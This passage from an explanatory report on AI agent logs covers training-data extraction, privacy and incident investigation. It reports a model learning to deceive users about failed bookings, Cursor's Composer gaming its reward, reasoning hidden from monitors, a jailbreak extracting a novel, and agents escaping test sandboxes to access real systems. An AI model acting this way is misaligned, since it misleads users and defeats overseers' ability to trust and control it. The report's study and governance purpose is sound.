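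If the pump company went out of business and sold its archive, the sale might include the Brightline contract, the trajectory and the argument that followed. Confidentiality terms in the contract might prohibit this, but Brightline would have to learn of the sale to enforce them.

### Whether a model can repeat private text

Models don't store text like a database, as Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains, but they can still reproduce some of the text they trained on.

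Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that a language model can reproduce text it was trained on. They had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages, picked out 1,800 that looked likely to be memorised and found 604 that matched its training data. One contained a person's name, email address and phone number. Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it sometimes produced other text instead, and they recovered more than 10,000 passages from its training data for about $200.

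Later models could still reproduce text from their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue. After the researchers got around its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost 96% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. GPT-4.1 produced only about 4% of the book before it refused to continue.

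Models memorise text far more readily when it appears many times in their training data. A famous novel appears in many places on the internet, so a model's ability to repeat one is a poor guide to whether it would repeat Dana's prompt. The price of castings in one conversation is probably safe, but some workplace text is logged repeatedly. A coding tool may send the same file to the model with every request, and an agent's software may resend the whole history at each step. If that file contains a password, the password could appear in the logs thousands of times unless the developer removes the duplicates.

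The training method also affects how likely a model is to repeat its training data. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu et al., 2024) tested a small Google code-completion model by giving it the beginnings of training examples and checking whether it produced the rest. The model was much less likely to repeat examples used for reinforcement learning than examples used for direct fine-tuning. But reinforcement learning usually didn't remove text that the model had already memorised during fine-tuning. On this evidence, Tomas's code is less likely to be repeated if a developer uses his Tab press as a score than if the developer trains the model to copy what he accepted.

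Developers can test before release whether a model might reveal private information from its training data. Carlini and colleagues planted random secrets in training data and measured how readily a model would reveal them. Google used the test on Smart Compose, a Gmail feature trained on millions of users' emails.

A stronger safeguard is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one example can affect the model. Google used it to train VaultGemma, released in 2025, and found no detectable memorisation. However, the protection reduced performance, and VaultGemma did about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The protection also applied to individual passages of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for information repeated across many passages, such as a supplier's price list that might appear in hundreds of them.

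### Training a model to please its users

Training on feedback has a different risk, because people don't always reward the most accurate answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed people's choices between pairs of AI answers. Agreement with the user's existing views was one of the best predictors of which one they preferred.

OpenAI encountered this problem on a large scale on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

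OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Combined with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. The usual tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version of the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

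OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account doesn't establish how much the clicks contributed. A controlled study by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), gives better evidence that feedback can cause such behaviour. They trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a model that helped users book travel learned to tell them a booking had succeeded when the booking system had failed. In other tests, where only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognise and mislead those users while behaving normally with almost everyone else.

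Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, but the booking result closely resembles Dana's case. Before she saw the invoice, she would probably have rated "Supplier has confirmed" higher than "Supplier hasn't replied, so I haven't ordered anything." A vendor that trained on the first night's rating could make its agent more likely to repeat the behavior that caused the dispute.

Scoring by results avoids some of this, but models can exploit that scoring too. When Cursor started training Composer on live use, it discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because those attempts never received a negative score. Cursor began counting them as failures. Later, Composer began to ask users more clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers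 noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code soon notice when they don't get it. The argument is good for Tomas's work but weaker for an overnight purchase, where everything could look fine for three weeks.

### Why deletion comes too late

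Anthropic promises not to use a deleted Claude chat for future training, but this doesn't cover training done before the chat was deleted. If a developer trains models as quickly as Cursor does, a log could affect a new model the same afternoon it was written, long before a 30-day deletion period ended.

A developer can't simply subtract Tomas's log from a model after training on it. Each round of training starts from the weights that the last one produced, and each weight reflects an enormous number of examples. Even if the developer kept a list of every log it used, it couldn't tell from the list what the model would have been like without Tomas's log.

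The surest way to remove a log's influence from a model is to go back to a version from before the log was used and train again without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed a method that needs less computation. Developers divide the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers, so that deleting a log means retraining only the model that used it. They have to choose this design at the start, and the combined model can be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data.

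Other methods try to remove knowledge from a model after it has been trained. Zhang and colleagues tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). With methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the model retained an average of 21% of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. When the researchers stored the weights less precisely, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%, because much of the knowledge had only been hidden.

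Regulators can order a company to destroy a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. But the pump company is unlikely to get a vendor's model deleted over the logs of one night's purchasing, so before the agent places its first order, the company needs to settle whether the vendor may train on the agent's trajectories.

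## How investigators reconstruct what an agent did

The pump company needs the trajectory of Dana's purchase to find out what went wrong, which is a more immediate need than training. In the earlier lawsuit example, the vendor's software deleted the log on 2 October, before the company asked for it. Suppose instead that Marta, the company's internal auditor, asks for a copy on 30 September, the day after the Brightline salesman's phone call, and the vendor sends it.

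Many investigations start with a phone call like this one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The pump company's monitoring tool had little to detect because every tool call that night succeeded.

### Marta's investigation

Marta begins with the agent's instructions. Dana told it to bring the contract down to the new price, order 4,000 castings and not wait for her. She didn't say whether to wait for Brightline. The model also received the company's standing instructions and possibly some notes from memory. If the standing instructions included a line such as "treat any reply from a supplier as acceptance", whoever wrote it would bear much of the blame. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storing the full context (all the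 text available to the model at each step) because some of it may exist only while the agent is running.

She then checks what the agent read. She needs the text each tool returned, not just the file name, because someone may have edited the contract since or the tool may have returned only part of it. The trajectory includes clause 7, under which the price changes "once both parties confirm in writing", so she knows the agent received the condition.

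Investigators can establish what the agent did from the recorded times. The agent changed the price at 01:16:20 and emailed Brightline 42 seconds later. It booked the order 33 seconds after it opened an automatic receipt.

Marta can't tell who approved the price change. The trajectory has no approval field, so either nobody approved the change or the software failed to record the approval. She also can't tell whose permissions the agent used. If it worked under Dana's login, the contract system will attribute the change to Dana, even though she was asleep at the time. Pustozerova and colleagues advise recording the identity behind every tool call for this reason. They also distinguish an agent's intended autonomy from the autonomy it had during the incident. The vendor may have designed this agent to ask before changing a price, and someone at the pump company may have turned that requirement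 off.

Marta can report that the agent acted too early, but not whether it broke the company's approval rules or who gave it the power to act. To find out, she has to look at the contract system's settings and interview people.

### Sorting the causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a method for the next step, explaining the failure. The method is adapted from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes instead of stopping at the pilot's last mistake. It sorts the causes into three groups.

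| Group | Possible cause of order 8841 | What Marta would check |
|---|---|---|
| System factors: how developers trained and built the agent | The vendor trained it on users' ratings, which favoured reports of success | The vendor's training documents and list of recent changes |
| Contextual factors: the task, tools and information it had | It could edit contract prices without anyone's approval | Permissions, Dana's message, the text of Brightline's reply |
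| Cognitive errors: mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | It treated a receipt as an agreement | The trajectory, including any reasoning text |

Ezell and colleagues label some visible mistakes "cognitive" without assuming that agents think like people. The label is useful because different mistakes need different remedies. If the agent had never opened the inbox, the vendor could fix that failure of observation by making the check compulsory. This agent opened the inbox but misread the reply, which is a failure of understanding and harder to fix.

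One incident can have causes in all three groups. The pump company can't retrain the model, but it can take away the agent's permission to edit prices, which would have prevented the dispute no matter how the agent interpreted the email.

### What to keep and what to share

An investigator outside the company would have less information than Marta. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's workplace Copilot that could have let attackers extract confidential data. Researchers reported it in 2025 and Microsoft fixed it. The public notices described what could happen, but outsiders couldn't tell why the model had complied or whether the fix addressed the cause. For that, they would have needed the activity logs, the model's reasoning text and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix.

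Ezell and colleagues don't propose publishing all of this. They separate what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep in case an investigator asks for it:

- The report should name the exact version of the model and the system, describe the tools and what they allowed the agent to do, and include logs with sensitive details removed.
- The company should keep complete inputs and outputs for every component, with times and anonymised identifiers. It should also keep a history of changes to the system, any errors the tools returned, and the state of each tool before, during and after the task.

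For order 8841, the state of the tools includes the old price of €41.20. Marta has that price only because the contract system returned it when the agent saved the new price.

Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that zero data retention can make a full investigation impossible. They suggest that offering it only to approved customers could at least reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. That wouldn't help in Dana's case, because the agent made its mistake while working for an honest customer. They also suggest keeping logs longer when an agent can make purchases or help with financial decisions, even if nothing has gone wrong.

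A log kept for only six months could be gone before anyone questions the agent's memory, as with the planted note in the hiring example. If the note about Dana's standing preference led to another disputed order the following April, Marta couldn't check the note against the message Dana sent.

Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to record every time an agent reads or changes its memory. They say it is an open research question how much activity before and after an incident a log needs to cover.

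Some of the evidence is outside the agent's software. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators also need the organisational context, such as who approved the system, which risks the company accepted and how staff were supposed to raise concerns. If Tomas had warned his manager in July that the agent could change prices on its own, that warning would be in an email or not recorded at all.

### Measuring how complete a log is

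Marta discovered the missing approval field only after an order had gone wrong. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure such gaps. Two of its measures concern actions relevant to the company's rules, such as tool calls, payments, approvals and handoffs to another agent.

Action Coverage Rate is the share of those actions that appear in the log at all:

ACR = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions

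Record Fidelity measures how much detail the log has about the actions it does include. For each one, the investigator lists the fields needed to reconstruct its effect, works out what fraction of them the log contains, and averages the fractions:

RF = average of (needed fields in the log ÷ needed fields), over the recorded actions

Suppose the vendor had refused to hand over the trajectory, and Marta had only the pump company's monitoring tool, which records no content by default. For each action, she would want the name of the tool the agent called, the time, the arguments and the result. The monitoring tool recorded the name and time of six calls but missed the seventh because nobody had connected it to the agent's memory. She would then add what she could find in the company's order system and mail server.

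| Action | Fields in the monitoring log | Fields after adding the other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Read the contract | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Look up the steel index | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Change the price | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Email Brightline | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Read the inbox | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Book the order | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Save the memory note | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The inbox gets three fields because the mail server still has Brightline's reply but not the search that the agent ran to find it.

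Coverage is 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86, in both columns. Fidelity starts at 0.5 because every recorded action has half its fields. With the other systems, it rises to (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 1) ÷ 6, or 0.79. Marta could therefore recover much of the night's work without the vendor's help, but she would still know nothing about the note.

These scores have two weaknesses. They count every action and field equally, so a log could score 0.95 and still lack the one detail that matters. Marta also needs to know how many actions the agent took to calculate coverage, and she can't get that number from an incomplete log. In this example, she can count the actions in the full trajectory. In practice, the measure is probably most useful before a company starts using an agent, when engineers can give the agent a test task with known steps and check which ones reach the log.

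Even perfect scores on these four fields wouldn't solve Marta's problem with the approval. Suppose she has the full trajectory again and checks it against three company rules:

1. Contact the supplier before changing a contract price. The agent broke this rule, because it changed the price first.
2. Check the supplier's replies before ordering. The agent complied.
3. Get a manager's approval for any order above €100,000. Marta can't decide, because the log has no field for approvals.

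Nian and colleagues call the share of rules that investigators can check using a log the Structural Policy Decidability Rate, which here is two thirds. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, investigators can't use the log to check that rule, however many events it contains. Marta's company could log a thousand times as many events with the same fields and still not know whether a manager had approved the order.

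The measure covers only rules that software can check mechanically. For example, software can confirm that a reply from Brightline arrived before the order, but a person has to judge whether "We have received your email" amounts to an agreement.

### Evidence that better logging is practical

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results, all from tools they built themselves.

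In one, they scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 44% of which they classed as critical. They reason that software with weak security is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. This evidence is indirect, and the count may include many false alarms. A later version of the same scanner reported 680 problems in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them as likely false alarms. Most of those came from OpenClaw's deliberately permissive design for plug-ins, so the error rate for the six projects may well be lower.

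The experiment with Aegis, a checkpoint between the model and its tools, is more useful to a company like Marta's. Aegis checks each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it until a person decides. It records the decision with the call's arguments and result. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly interfered with 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the one to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. If the pump company had used such a checkpoint with a rule about price changes, the agent would have stopped at 01:16 until someone approved the change, and the record would have included the field Marta was missing.

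Aegis records which agent made a call, but not always who or what gave that agent the job.

The researchers also tested what investigators can recover when the logs are gone. Their method slightly changes each agent's wording so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which part of a document. With teams of four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it scored only 22% to 24% on a measure of attribution to whole agents, though the alternatives scored at most 4%. The method could help establish which of several agents wrote the email to Brightline, but it couldn't recover the old price or a missing approval.

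Nian and colleagues haven't yet done a complete audit of a working system, and they tested no commercial agents. Their results are good evidence that companies can practically log approvals and tool calls properly, but they don't show how often commercial products fail to do so.

### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

Marta could save time by reading the agent's closing summary instead of the trajectory. The summary might report that Brightline agreed to the new price and order 8841 is booked. Shi and DiFranzo identify two problems with relying on such summaries. A short account of a long task can hide the step that mattered, and the system that took the action may also write the justification for it.

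For example, if an agent can't open a contract and guesses the price, its summary might include only the price. The trajectory would contain the failed attempt to open the file.

The reasoning text is harder to dismiss, because the model wrote it before it acted. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's reasoning text revealed its plan to cheat on a coding task. But they also cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer. OpenAI's researchers also found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour.

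So the line "Supplier has confirmed. Booking now." suggests a theory Marta can test, that the agent booked the order because it mistook the receipt for an agreement. The vendor could test this by recreating the situation at 01:19 in a simulated order system and running it many times with the automatic receipt, a clear refusal or no reply from Brightline. If the agent orders after the receipt but not after a refusal or silence, that supports the theory. If it orders in all three cases, the reply made no difference, and the line about confirmation didn't explain the order.

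Rerunning the agent as a test requires the full context and the same version of the model, with the same settings. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping those details for this purpose. If the vendor has since replaced the model, a rerun shows only what the new model would do.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

This reconstruction is reliable only if nobody has altered the trajectory. The vendor might want to change the log to show that its agent waited for Brightline's answer, and the pump company might want to remove Dana's instruction to hurry. Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues compared offered any protection against such changes.

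A common protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length, and the same data always produces the same number. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

In a toy version with small numbers, each hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 10, adding the number in the new entry and dividing by 97. The chain starts from zero. Suppose someone later tries to hide the price cut by changing the new price in the log from 3,790 cents to the old price of 4,120.

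| Entry | Number in the entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New price, in cents | 3,790, later altered to 4,120 | 7 | 46 |
| Messages from Brightline | 1 | 71 | 73 |
| Castings ordered | 4,000 | 54 | 74 |

The person altered only the first entry, but that changes all three hashes, because each hash depends on the ones before it. If the log still contains the original hashes, anyone who repeats the arithmetic will get 46 where the log has 7.

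A careful forger would replace all three hashes. The chain would then be consistent again, but it would end in 74 instead of 54. Marta can detect this only if someone kept the original 54 where the forger couldn't reach it. For example, a company might send the latest hash to an outside party every hour. The software can also sign entries with a secret key, so a forger without the key can't produce a valid replacement. Aegis combines signatures with a hash chain.

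The toy version has only 97 possible results, so a forger could easily find another price that gives 7. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose hashes are 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that the software never logged. Suppose the software had failed to record the price change. The chain would start with Brightline's message, giving a hash of 1, and continue with the order, giving 33. Marta could repeat the arithmetic and get the same hashes, because there was never a hash for the missing entry. A hash chain also couldn't reveal the memory note that the monitoring tool missed.

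The chain also preserves false statements. If the agent wrote "Supplier has confirmed", an intact chain is good evidence that it wrote those words but no evidence that the supplier confirmed anything.

The company also can't add the protection afterwards. If the vendor signs the log on 30 September, when Marta asks for it, the signature can show that nobody has changed the log since then, but not that nobody changed it during the previous four weeks. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an agent may manipulate logs if an attacker has taken it over. It is therefore safer for software that the agent can't access to record events as they happen.

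### What the logs settled in two laboratory incidents

In July 2026, two AI companies had to carry out much larger investigations like Marta's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of stored transcripts from tests of its models' hacking skills. The company found that Claude models had reached the internet during tests built by another company, and had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

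Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident on 21 July. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that were affected. That is about one in 23,500, so checking a small random sample would probably have missed them.

After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious.

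Anthropic used the transcripts to establish which runs were involved and whose systems the models had entered, so it could notify the organisations. The transcripts also suggested a common source, since the same outside partner had built all four tests. Without stored transcripts, Anthropic would have had little chance of finding any of this months or even days later.

The search could find only what the transcripts contained, so the first stage might have missed a run that reached the internet without leaving an address or similar sign in its transcript. It is also hard to say how the models came to treat real systems as fair targets. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A transcript can show that Claude received those instructions, but any reasoning text about them has the limits described above.

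Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the access to a misconfigured test environment and describes a deeper analysis that was still under way, with plans for an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It also mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Those testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The transcripts of both tests could show a connection to a public website, so an investigator would need to know how the testers had set up each one to tell which connection was a fault. Marta likewise needs to know whether the agent was meant to have the power to change prices.

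In the incident that OpenAI disclosed, its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's first notice, on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials. A technical reconstruction on 27 July added a detailed timeline and a count of the agents' actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

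Dubach warns against reading too much into such findings. Even if investigators see no bulk copying in the logs they reviewed, data could have left by a route those logs didn't cover. Even if nobody published a tampered software package, the agents might have had the power to do so.

Hugging Face could investigate its own systems, but OpenAI had the records of what the agents did. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, suggested that companies like OpenAI could "analyze the agent logs and traces" to see what their agents had been doing, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August. OpenAI had still not disclosed some details, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

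Nian and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of how several organisations can reach a joint conclusion when each has part of the evidence and none has the whole log. Marta was lucky that her vendor cooperated.

### The Justice Department's memo

US prosecutors now have instructions to ask whether a company could carry out such an investigation. On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued guidance for assessing compliance programmes, the internal rules and checks companies use to prevent crime. It applies to companies that develop, deploy or use AI, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026).

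The Justice Department calls AI "super intelligence" because President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term. Goudsward (2026) reported in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the department told its staff in October to adopt it. The term includes ordinary workplace tools, since a footnote in the memo ties it to the existing legal definition of AI, which is broad enough to cover an agent that buys castings.

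Blanche tells prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the AI system did and what people did around it, including their instructions, decisions and warnings (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). Prosecutors might ask whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

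The part about people matters because, under the memo, unexpected behaviour by an AI system doesn't by itself make a company criminally liable. For many offences, prosecutors have to show that someone responsible took part knowingly or deliberately avoided finding out. Suppose an agent at the pump company overcharges a US government agency for spare parts. A log might show that a manager told the agent to inflate the price, or that the agent misread a table and nobody knew. Without logs, the company would find it harder to prove the innocent explanation. If Tomas had warned his manager about the pricing, the trajectory alone wouldn't give prosecutors the reliable account they want.

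Under the memo, prosecutors should examine choices such as zero data retention, asking whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of the work and whether the company kept other evidence. The memo doesn't prohibit zero data retention. The pump company would have a good answer if its model provider stored nothing but the company kept its own complete trajectories. Its answer would be much weaker if it had given an agent control of government invoices and arranged for nobody to keep a log.

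The guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and doesn't require any particular way of keeping records (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). A company therefore doesn't break the law just by failing the reconstruction test. But prosecutors consider compliance programmes when they decide whether to charge a company, so poor records could still hurt it. Prosecutors may also give credit to a sensible programme that failed to prevent a crime, particularly if the company detected the problem early enough to fix and report it, so good records could help.

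The department may revise the guidance, and prosecutors have had no time to apply it. Robinson suggests watching how prosecutors treat a company that chose to delete its logs because of privacy law.

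## How stored logs are leaked, stolen and misused

The trajectory that Marta used to investigate order 8841 contains the terms of the Brightline contract, the price of the castings and the fact that Dana was in hospital on Wednesday. A thief could use these details to convincingly impersonate Brightline in an email asking the pump company to pay the invoice into a new bank account.

The pump company stores its contracts, orders and email separately, each with its own permissions, so without the log the thief would have to break into several systems to collect all this. The agent's log copies parts of all three into one file, and anyone who can open that file can read them. Chat logs gather material in the same way, because people paste in broken source code, customer complaints and draft plans for closing a factory.

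Passwords and access keys are often the most valuable part of a stolen log. An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends to prove it is allowed to use a service, usually without a second check such as a code sent to a phone. Keys get into logs when engineers paste settings files into a chat or when a coding agent opens those files. A stolen key works until someone cancels it, and it can give access to systems unrelated to the conversation.

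The law firm Brooks Kushman's *AI Security and Access Controls* warns that keeping prompts and outputs puts more data, and more valuable data, within attackers' reach. The firm adds that agents' memory can create copies outside a company's usual data inventory. The company may not think to check those copies after a theft.

### Databases without a password

In January 2025, Wiz, a cloud-security company, examined about 30 public web addresses belonging to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer. Within minutes, its researchers found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. One table held over a million log entries dating from 6 January, including API keys and users' chats in plain text. An intruder could also have taken full control of the database.

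One table in the DeepSeek database that Wiz found exposed had a column called `span_name`, so it was probably a monitoring log of the kind OpenTelemetry standardises, with content recording switched on. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it, but Wiz didn't establish whether anyone else had already copied the logs.

In a larger case that came to light in October 2026, researchers at Cybernews found open cloud storage belonging to 302.ai, an AI platform, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Among its 17.6 million files were over 144,000 logs of AI chats with personal details in them. The researchers didn't confirm any malicious access. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* that the other files included business documents.

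Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes a similar leak as a familiar failure that logging every interaction made worse.

### The assistant at McKinsey

In February 2026, a start-up called Codewall used an AI agent to hack Lilli, the AI assistant that McKinsey's consultants use to search the firm's research. According to The Stack, the agent found 22 endpoints that required no login. One of them had a flaw that let an outsider send commands to the database inside an ordinary request. The agent got in within two hours and used $20 worth of tokens.

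An AI agent that breached McKinsey's internal AI platform could reach 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, on subjects such as strategy, mergers and client work. Accounts differ on what else it reached. The Stack reports 728,000 private files, while the OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports 728,000 file names, which would reveal much less.

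McKinsey fixed the flaw within hours. It said its investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that Codewall or anyone else had accessed clients' confidential information. This doesn't necessarily contradict Codewall, whose figures describe what its agent could reach, not what it copied. Codewall sells this kind of testing, so it has a reason to make the result sound dramatic, but its founder says McKinsey's staff checked and amended Codewall's account before publication.

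He also says McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. An attempt costs $20, so an attacker can afford to be unselective about which companies to try.

### A supplier that kept the logs

A company can secure its own systems and still lose its logs through a supplier. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks AI to run some of the models in its product. Fireworks had promised in its contract not to keep Notion's data (Cornelißen, 2026, *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*). In November 2026, Notion found out that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used".

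The theft began one step further away. On 23 October, someone attacked a cloud provider that ran development machines for Fireworks, and reached those machines the next day. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes how the news travelled back:

| Date | What Notion learned or did |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Fireworks reports a theft, but the data appears to be Notion's invented test data |
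| 3 November | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks says the thieves may have reached customers' data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which data they reached |
| 9 November | Notion contacts the affected customers |

Notion customers whose chats were stolen waited more than two weeks to be told, and deleting the data on 4 November was too late to help them. The theft affected fewer than 1% of workspaces. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Notion told those customers to change any passwords or keys they had pasted into its AI, and later said the stolen material included keys for other companies' services.

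Before the transcripts were stolen, Notion had been using them for Insights, a feature that helps customers understand how they use AI. An employer might well use such a feature to oversee its staff's use of AI, but in this case the feature created another copy of the transcripts that could be stolen.

Together AI, another company that runs models for customers, leaked customers' prompts through its own coding agent. The agent published a credential in a public code repository, and the credential gave access to a private store of the prompts, according to Faisal (2026) in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*. Together had collected these prompt samples for software testing, mostly on four days in June and July 2026. An outsider downloaded them and tried out the secrets they contained, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored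 prompt samples*.

### Two million prompts with bait

Some of the secrets in Together's samples were decoys planted by security researchers. Companies often don't notice when someone has copied their logs, so researchers at Dragos, an industrial security company, looked for a way to detect the copying from outside. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes the results.

From July to November 2026, the team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and working keys, some for empty Amazon cloud accounts. Nobody else had those keys, so if someone used one, the team knew that person had read the prompt and which service had received it.

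Dragos planted secrets in AI prompts as bait and discovered thefts at three companies that host AI models. None of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, attackers took every request the team sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). The attackers tested some keys within hours, then searched for more credentials and tried to add users of their own.

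Three is a minimum. The method can't detect a thief who copies a prompt to read about a company's plans and ignores the keys.

In the other two thefts, some of the stolen requests carried a marker asking for zero data retention. OpenRouter passes customers' prompts to many such hosts. It afterwards dropped three of them and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). OpenRouter said the researchers had found no breach of its own systems.

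Even a host that honours the marker can't protect a prompt from an intruder who is already on its servers. NEAR AI (2026), which offers private AI services, reported that an intruder on 8 November could have watched requests as a server processed them, including those in its confidential mode. The intruder also took the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents, and two customers had API keys exposed in logs. Not storing prompts would have protected past requests but not the ones being processed.

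### Conversations that users published by mistake

In 2025, some ChatGPT users accidentally exposed their own logs. ChatGPT let users create a public link to a conversation and tick a box to make it "discoverable", and many apparently misunderstood the box or ticked it by mistake. Almost 4,500 conversations turned up in Google's results, some about mental health, according to a Fast Company report cited in Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*.

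OpenAI withdrew the option that let ChatGPT chats appear on Google and worked to have the pages removed from search results. Its security chief said the feature gave people too many opportunities to share things accidentally (quoted in Malwarebytes, *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google*, 2025).

The number is far smaller than McKinsey's 46.5 million messages, and nobody broke into anything. But a search engine is easier to use than a stolen database. If Dana had shared a chat about Brightline's prices this way, a rival could have found it by searching for the supplier's name.

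### Software that copies chats from the browser

Dana might also install a browser extension, a small program that adds features to her browser. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* first reported a campaign in which attackers imitated a legitimate extension that puts an AI chat panel beside any web page. Their versions provided the panel but also copied users' conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

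People installed these extensions about 900,000 times, and Microsoft detected activity in more than 20,000 organisations' accounts. The extensions recorded excerpts from chats and nearly every web address the user visited, including those of internal company sites. They sent this data to the attackers at regular intervals, then deleted the local copy, which left less evidence for investigators. Users could decline the data collection at first, but later updates turned it back on. AI-driven browsers sometimes downloaded the extensions without the user's explicit approval.

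We can't tell from the number of installations how many people typed anything valuable, but each installation could have exposed conversations that an employer's AI contract was supposed to protect. The extension reads the text on the user's screen, so the vendor's retention period makes no difference.

Ordinary advertising and analytics software can collect chats from the same place. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 42 chatbots, including some for health and legal questions, and traced each data transfer to the user action that triggered it. Half of the sites sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Many also sent users' email addresses, which let the tracking company connect a conversation with a person. A title such as "Asking for sick leave before surgery" could alone embarrass someone.

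### Stored text that acts as an instruction

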